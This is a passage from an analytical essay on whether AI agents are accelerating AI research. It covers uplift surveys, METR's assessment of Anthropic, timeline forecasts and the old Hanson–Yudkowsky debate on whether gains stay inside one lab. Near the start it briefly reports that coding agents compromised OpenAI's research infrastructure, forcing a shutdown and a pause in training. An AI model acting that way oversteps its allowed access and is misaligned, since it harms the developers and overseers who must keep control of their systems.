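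It also leaves out the delays that agents cause, which a fair estimate of net uplift would subtract. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

### How often agents succeed without help

In November, OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

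| Tasks that would take a person | Completed without help in March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a laboratory hands the monitoring to agents and leaves the coding to its staff, they may soon spend most of their time on that coding.

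Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take three hours by hand, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes every failed task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the ten tasks take the researcher about 28 hours instead of 30. At 46%, they take about 21 hours, an uplift of 1.4. Real researchers probably do better because they can often rescue a failed attempt with a short instruction.

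OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the models. Researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement.

The most useful number in the November report may come from OpenAI asking researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. With Greenblatt's weights, that would make research 1.3 times as fast. The answer about compute implies research is 1.2 times as fast.

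METR had asked its respondents a similar question, and the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. But most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer, so the salary an employee would give up is a poor measure of the tools' value. OpenAI avoided this problem by asking about resources that the team needs for its research, though the answers are still opinions. If people imagined going back to last year's agents instead of having none, their answers understate the total gain.

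Most of this evidence from 2026 fits an uplift of 1.5 to 3 for researchers at leading laboratories, which would make their research perhaps 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. Both ranges are judgments, because nobody has yet run a controlled trial inside a laboratory.

### What a good measurement would look like

A company could answer much of this question by randomly assigning its research teams to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier for a month, with the same number of people and chips. Reviewers who didn't know which model each team had used would then judge the results, ideally by how much computation each accepted improvement saves. This would measure the value of the work instead of the amount of activity, and would account for time spent checking work and repairing damage. Because the company would choose the teams, those who most dislike working without new tools couldn't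 decline to take part.

If the newest model makes teams 1.5 times as productive as the older one does, such a trial would cut the output of the teams without it by a third for a month. The results might also be inconclusive, since one lucky discovery could outweigh everything else that happened that month. And the teams with the older model would benefit from any code the newer one had written for the rest of the company, so the measured difference would be too small.

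METR has considered cheaper options. Trials could be shorter and pay better, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. Researchers could set fixed tasks, which would stop participants from holding tasks back but might make the tasks less like real work. Randomly assigning people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI would also prevent this, but even more people might refuse to take part. For surveys, METR recommends asking about value and surveying managers, who have to decide whether AI is worth its cost.

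Other measures of code output are better than counting lines. Epoch AI had three AI models read each of about 7,500 changes to OpenAI's public Codex program and estimate how long a person would have needed to make it. Wordy solutions to simple problems should inflate this estimate less than they inflate a line count. But the method still measures effort, so a difficult change that nobody needed would count in full.

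Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. That share will need a careful definition, because in most current projects a person has the idea and an agent writes and tests the code. Outsiders could use the efficiency and spending figures to check whether research had sped up more than extra chips and staff would explain.

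A company would also have to repeat its measurement with every new model, because the strength of the feedback depends on how much uplift rises from one model to the next.

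## Has AI progress itself sped up?

If AI makes research faster, AI progress should speed up. By most measures it has. But the speedup began in 2024, when AI could do very little research, so faster progress is not by itself a sign that AI is speeding up research.

### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR originally estimated that the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it has doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, so it now grows tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The faster trend may partly reflect which tasks METR chose. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and judged that progress was maybe 50% faster than it used to be.

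Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its own models. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. By these figures the time horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. They show no further acceleration in the year when Anthropic's engineers began handing work to coding agents, though three models are too few to establish a slowdown. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks that models complete half the time, and on the trend or slightly below it for tasks they complete 80% of the time.

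The time horizon is also less useful for the newest models because METR is running out of long tasks. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration in four measures. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the historical data, some straight and some bending upward, and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new training method can therefore speed up progress with little help from AI, as new methods have in other industries.

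Scores have since risen above even the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch index in November, higher than the trend in reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted.

### Inside one laboratory

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI. To look for acceleration when it assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date chosen. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. A gain of that size had previously taken about six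 months.

But Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger family of models. A larger model can raise the score once without speeding up later gains. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error.

Better evidence came out in November. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on training compute, staffing and models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Different ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4.

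Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once at Mythos Preview and otherwise rose at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the points on METR's graph quite well.

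Outsiders can't easily check which reading is right. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but readers have to trust its judgment on the most important points.

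### Faster inputs or stronger feedback?

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, AI need not be the cause. Staff and training compute at the leading laboratories have been growing severalfold a year. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Fast-growing inputs don't fully explain an acceleration, though. In the Jones equation, inputs that grow at a constant rate eventually produce progress at a constant rate. For progress to speed up without more help from AI, the inputs must have started growing faster or the research must have become easier. Faster input growth can also have a delayed effect, because progress moves only gradually toward the pace its inputs can sustain. A hiring boom in 2024 might still be raising the pace of progress in 2026.

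A short example shows how one could tell the explanations apart. Three laboratories each double their algorithmic efficiency every six months while adding staff and chips. Then all three stop adding them. In the first laboratory AI gives no help with research, in the second it helps about as much as Cunningham and colleagues' figures for Anthropic imply, and in the third the feedback is above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If the next doubling still takes six months in each, the later ones take:

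| Doubling after the freeze | No help (p = 0.5) | Some help (p = 0.8) | Strong feedback (p = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 6.9 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 12 months | 7.9 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth | 17 months | 9.1 months | 4 months |

Before the freeze, the three laboratories' efficiency records look the same. Even after two more doublings, which take about a year, the first laboratory is only a little over three months behind the third. No leading laboratory has volunteered for such a freeze, so researchers have to estimate AI's contribution indirectly.

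METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this estimate, so outsiders can check it less than any other part of the assessment.

### How much would AI have to help?

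Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates what it would take to double the yearly gain in AI capabilities in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods. If each used to provide half of the yearly gain and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

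If finding better methods depends equally on labor and experimental compute, the uplift to labor must be the square of the speedup in methods, or between four and nine. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers at Anthropic now need an uplift of about ten, which she compares to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

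An uplift of ten is far above the range of 1.5 to 3 that fits most of the evidence on researchers' output. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, but people have overestimated such gains before. Uplift may have risen steeply since Anthropic polled its researchers in the spring, METR's central estimate may be too high, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Under the same assumptions, METR's lower figure of 1.4 requires methods to improve only 1.8 times as fast. That implies an uplift of about 3.2 before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which is much easier to reconcile with the other evidence.

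### What the developers say

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. According to the news site Decrypt, the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment, which are ordinary inputs.

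Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times* on November 29. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster launch schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

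Both accounts could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep its index rising steadily. AI could supply much of that effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making them come any faster. The number of releases is weak evidence of acceleration, since a company can turn one advance into several models that balance speed and quality differently. The October report is better evidence of whether progress has sped up because it refers to an index the company had tracked over time.

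Anthropic's statements also changed over a few months. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

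A twofold speedup matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

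### The AI Futures Project's estimate

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to change its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This follows roughly from METR's central figures, which are that progress has doubled and that AI is responsible for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

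The result therefore inherits the uncertainty in METR's figures:

| Overall speedup | Source of the figure | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR, including other laboratories' models | 1.3 |
| 1.63 | dprkay, with a separate jump at Mythos Preview | 1.5 |
| 2 | METR, central estimate | 1.7 |

Lifland and colleagues then ask when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They call such a system a superhuman AI researcher. They tried several methods:

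- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the trend in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, though they warn that the self-reports may be too optimistic.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Running their own model of AI progress and keeping only the runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if they also require a speedup of 1.2 in May.

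All of them now think such a system will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Several of these methods rely on data from one company over a short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date also relies on runs that were very unlikely under the group's model. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November, and the date uses only the runs that match the new figure. If the model is missing something important, discarding the other runs won't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the error but reached no strong conclusions, and they warn that they wrote quickly and may have made mistakes.

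### What experts had expected

The group's earlier forecasts show how quickly expectations changed. In April, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident, but they changed their minds again less than three months later.

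Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the laboratories had been warning about this for some time. If METR's central estimate is right, the speedup has exceeded Greenblatt's forecast, but if AI's contribution is closer to the 1.3 in the first row of the table, it is within his range.

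When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were divided on what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample leaned toward people already interested in the subject, since 182 researchers received invitations and some had published work on recursive self-improvement. One company researcher looked forward to a tool that would add "5x" to their coding speed. About six months later, the median researcher in Anthropic's poll reported producing four times as much with AI.

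The disagreement about explosive growth is harder to settle, because faster progress today doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore treats the new evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterward. He divides the feedback loop into three steps.

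In the first step, better models supply more research labor. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to believe. In the second, more labor adds to total research effort, if there are enough chips for experiments. The pace of progress has about doubled without running into a chip shortage, which he thinks rules out the most pessimistic views about chip bottlenecks. For example, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labor and compute would cap the gain in research effort at a doubling, too little for methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A shortage could still slow research later.

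In the third step, research effort produces better models. Some of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, which let the same effort produce more progress. Davidson counts this as evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought, though only slightly more if AI labor caused most of the acceleration. He also allows that many new methods may work only at larger scales. METR foresaw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

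## Would the gains stay inside one company?

If AI doubles the pace of research at every leading laboratory, none of them pulls ahead of the others. So the gradualists' second conclusion, that no single project will outrun the rest, depends less on how strong the feedback is than on whether it speeds up other projects about as much. Hanson asked how one small project could out-innovate the whole world. The answer depends largely on how much projects can learn and buy from one another, which he and Yudkowsky had already argued about in 2008.

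### The argument over sharing

In "Friendliness Factors", a chapter of his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone. He listed 15 things that affect how far the best firm gets ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows if firms buy parts from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. It also narrows if information leaks, especially if shared standards help rivals use what they learn. Hanson had come to consider leaks the main reason that first movers gained less from farming and industry than from some earlier changes.

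Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added two items, how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he explained why differences in design would keep gains local. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it. Even if they run the same code, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, and translation is much harder if their designs differ. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but not ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI, so each program had to do its own learning. Yudkowsky expected the same of improvements, since an AI can change its own code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. AIs that understood AI theory could get around this, but he expected a takeoff to begin before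 there were many of them.

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually start in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge on a few. He wrote that academic researchers neglect compatibility because they want to publish papers, but companies that sell software try much harder to match standards. He thought that creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design was "pure fantasy." He had more hope for projects like Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, because other AIs might share the result.

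Hanson was right about convergence, since nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Yudkowsky was right that AIs can't easily trade what they have learned. A company can't take one network's knowledge of chemistry and install it in a network it trained separately. But this matters less than he expected, because AIs can exchange text. An agent can read a rival's paper or program, and a developer can train a model on answers that another model wrote. Hanson's remark about raw data now looks wrong, though he added in the comments that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know, which is roughly what training on the internet does.

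Events have also not followed the order Yudkowsky expected. Several companies now have agents that can read AI research and improve training programs, and none of these companies has pulled far ahead of the others. He had allowed for this possibility but didn't find it reassuring. He argued that even if AIs shared improvements among themselves, people would be unable to install them in their own brains, and so would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology.

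### What rivals can buy or copy

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool planned to keep its main improvements to itself, but AI companies sell theirs. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief writes that every research advance improves the company's products, which reached 2.5 million businesses in September. One of these products is Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI's own researchers use.

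Companies that can buy the same tool don't necessarily get as much out of it. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. An agent also does little for AI research at a firm without enough chips to test its ideas. So "the rest of the world" in this argument is mostly a handful of well-equipped laboratories.

Some gains stay private even though the tool that helped produce them is for sale. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models for customers, which cut the cost of running them by 20%. A rival can't buy that software, but it can pay to use Sol to improve its own. If every laboratory saves about the same amount this way, none gains an advantage over the others.

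Rivals can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the proprietary models on December 3. The lag is longer for some abilities, such as the cybersecurity skills covered in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer later stops sharing, unlike a model that customers use over the internet.

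But 93 days understates how far ahead the leading laboratories' own researchers are, because they can use models nobody else has. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that people there were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If a laboratory uses a model for six months before releasing it, a developer 93 days behind the public models is about nine months behind that laboratory's researchers.

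The employees who want to hold models back want to do so for safety, not to dominate every industry. Either way, rivals would no longer be able to buy the best research tool. Since two companies have such models, this is better evidence that gains may stay within a small group than that they will stay within one company.

A company that keeps its best model private also gives up revenue from selling it, which leaves less to spend on the next one. As long as AI speeds up research only modestly, the sales are probably worth more than the secrecy. If it sped up research tenfold, UberTool's plan would look much more attractive.

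### When laboratories improve one another

Sharing can also make the whole field accelerate when no laboratory could do so alone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows this with a model based on a "reproduction number", much like the one that tells epidemiologists whether an outbreak will grow. For a single laboratory, it is:

R = (gain in research productivity from better AI) / (increase in the difficulty of further progress)

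Suppose a 1% improvement in a laboratory's AI makes its research 0.35% more productive but also makes further progress 0.5% harder. R is then 0.7. Because R is below 1, improvements die out, as they do in Yudkowsky's chain reaction when k is below 1. This threshold is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived.

Burtsev models several laboratories with the same kind of matrix that Davidson and colleagues use for fields of research. Improvements again grow if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

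Take two laboratories, A and B, each with an R of 0.7. Suppose that each also learns from the other, through papers, products and people who change jobs, with a strength of 0.5. Laboratory A now makes an extra improvement worth 100 points. In the next round, it leads to 70 more points at A and 50 at B. In the round after that, A gets 49 points from its own work (70% of 70) and 25 from B's (50% of 50), or 74 in all. The table compares this with what A would get if the laboratories shared nothing:

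| Round | A without sharing | A with sharing | B with sharing | Both with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| 2 | 49 | 74 | 70 | 144 |
| 3 | 34 | 87 | 86 | 173 |
| 4 | 24 | 104 | 104 | 207 |

With sharing, the total grows by 20% each round, although neither laboratory could sustain any growth alone. Sharing also shrinks A's lead over B by 80% each round, from 100 points to less than one by the third round.

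Laboratory A might try to keep learning from B while giving little away. When both laboratories have an R of 0.7, the eigenvalue is:

0.7 + √(what A learns from B × what B learns from A)

If A's strength of learning stays at 0.5 but B's falls to 0.05, this comes to only 0.86. B then has fewer new ideas for A to learn from, and improvements die out at both laboratories. Secrecy would backfire here only because A can't sustain the process alone. If A's own R were 1.1, it could keep everything secret and still accelerate.

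Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising the field. In one, closed laboratories share little, and the leader's own R is exactly 1. In another, every laboratory is below 1 but they share a lot. In the last, rival blocs of countries spend more on research but share less, and do so more slowly. The table shows how many years the first laboratory takes to reach broadly human-level AI and then a much higher level:

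| Organisation of the field | Years to human level | Years to the higher level | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

In Burtsev's simulation, progress in the final stretch is fastest under open exchange, even though he assumed 20% less research effort there than in the closed case. He chose the strength of every effect for illustration, and took the general timescale from surveys that put human-level AI around 2050. The simulation shows that a whole field could take off together, an outcome Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson in 2008 and thought would not happen. It can't show how likely that is, because nobody has measured how much one laboratory's advances help another.

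### What is a lead of three months worth?

Leaks might not help rivals much if the leader moves fast enough, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap, as it would in Hanson's fast-growing economy. Suppose a rival reaches the leader's level of algorithmic efficiency 93 days later. If efficiency triples each year, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as efficient as the rival's. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the lag stays at 93 days, the leader's software is about 16 times as efficient, so the leader could run about 16 times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips.

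In the fastest of Burtsev's other simulations, AI goes from human level to the higher level in 0.45 years, or about 164 days. A rival 93 days behind would reach human level when the leader was more than halfway through that period. In his slowest simulation with any feedback, the same progress takes almost 53 years, so a 93-day lead hardly matters.

The size of the leader's advantage therefore depends on whether the lag shrinks as progress speeds up, as Hanson assumed it would. If the lag fell from 93 days to about nine, the leader would still be only 1.3 times as efficient as its rivals. Rivals might catch up that quickly if they could buy the leader's agents, which would speed up their own research too. They couldn't if the leader kept its best agents private, or if catching up required training runs that still took three months.

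Hanson had also suggested that projects could deliberately limit a winner's advantage by agreeing to share information or to buy shares in one another, so that the losers of a race would still profit from it. On Overcoming Bias, he compared this with the board game *Imperial*, where players are bankers who can buy control of a hostile country instead of fighting it. Shares would spread the profits, but one laboratory could still have much more capable AI than the others.

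Several measurements could show which way things are going:

| What to measure | If gains spread | If gains stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' lag as progress speeds up | It shrinks in proportion | It stays at several months or grows |
| Time between internal use and sale | Weeks | Many months, or the model never goes on sale |
| Speedup at different laboratories | Similar | Large at one and small at the rest |
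| A laboratory that stops sharing with others | It slows down | It keeps its pace or pulls ahead |
| Uplift from a private model compared with the best one on sale | About the same | Much larger |

The evidence so far is mixed. Open-weight models lag by only a short time, which suggests that gains spread, at least once a model is public. But accounts of powerful unreleased models suggest that gains stay inside the company. Laboratories also seem to be speeding up by different amounts, judging by Google DeepMind's October report and METR's estimate for Anthropic, though the two use different measures.

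The uplift comparison would be the most direct test of whether the feedback is as strong outside the company as inside. In a randomized trial, a company could give some of its research teams its private model and the others the best model on the market. If the teams with the private model got twice as much done, the company would have an advantage its rivals couldn't buy. If both groups did equally well, a rival with enough chips could buy almost all the help the company gets from its own AI.
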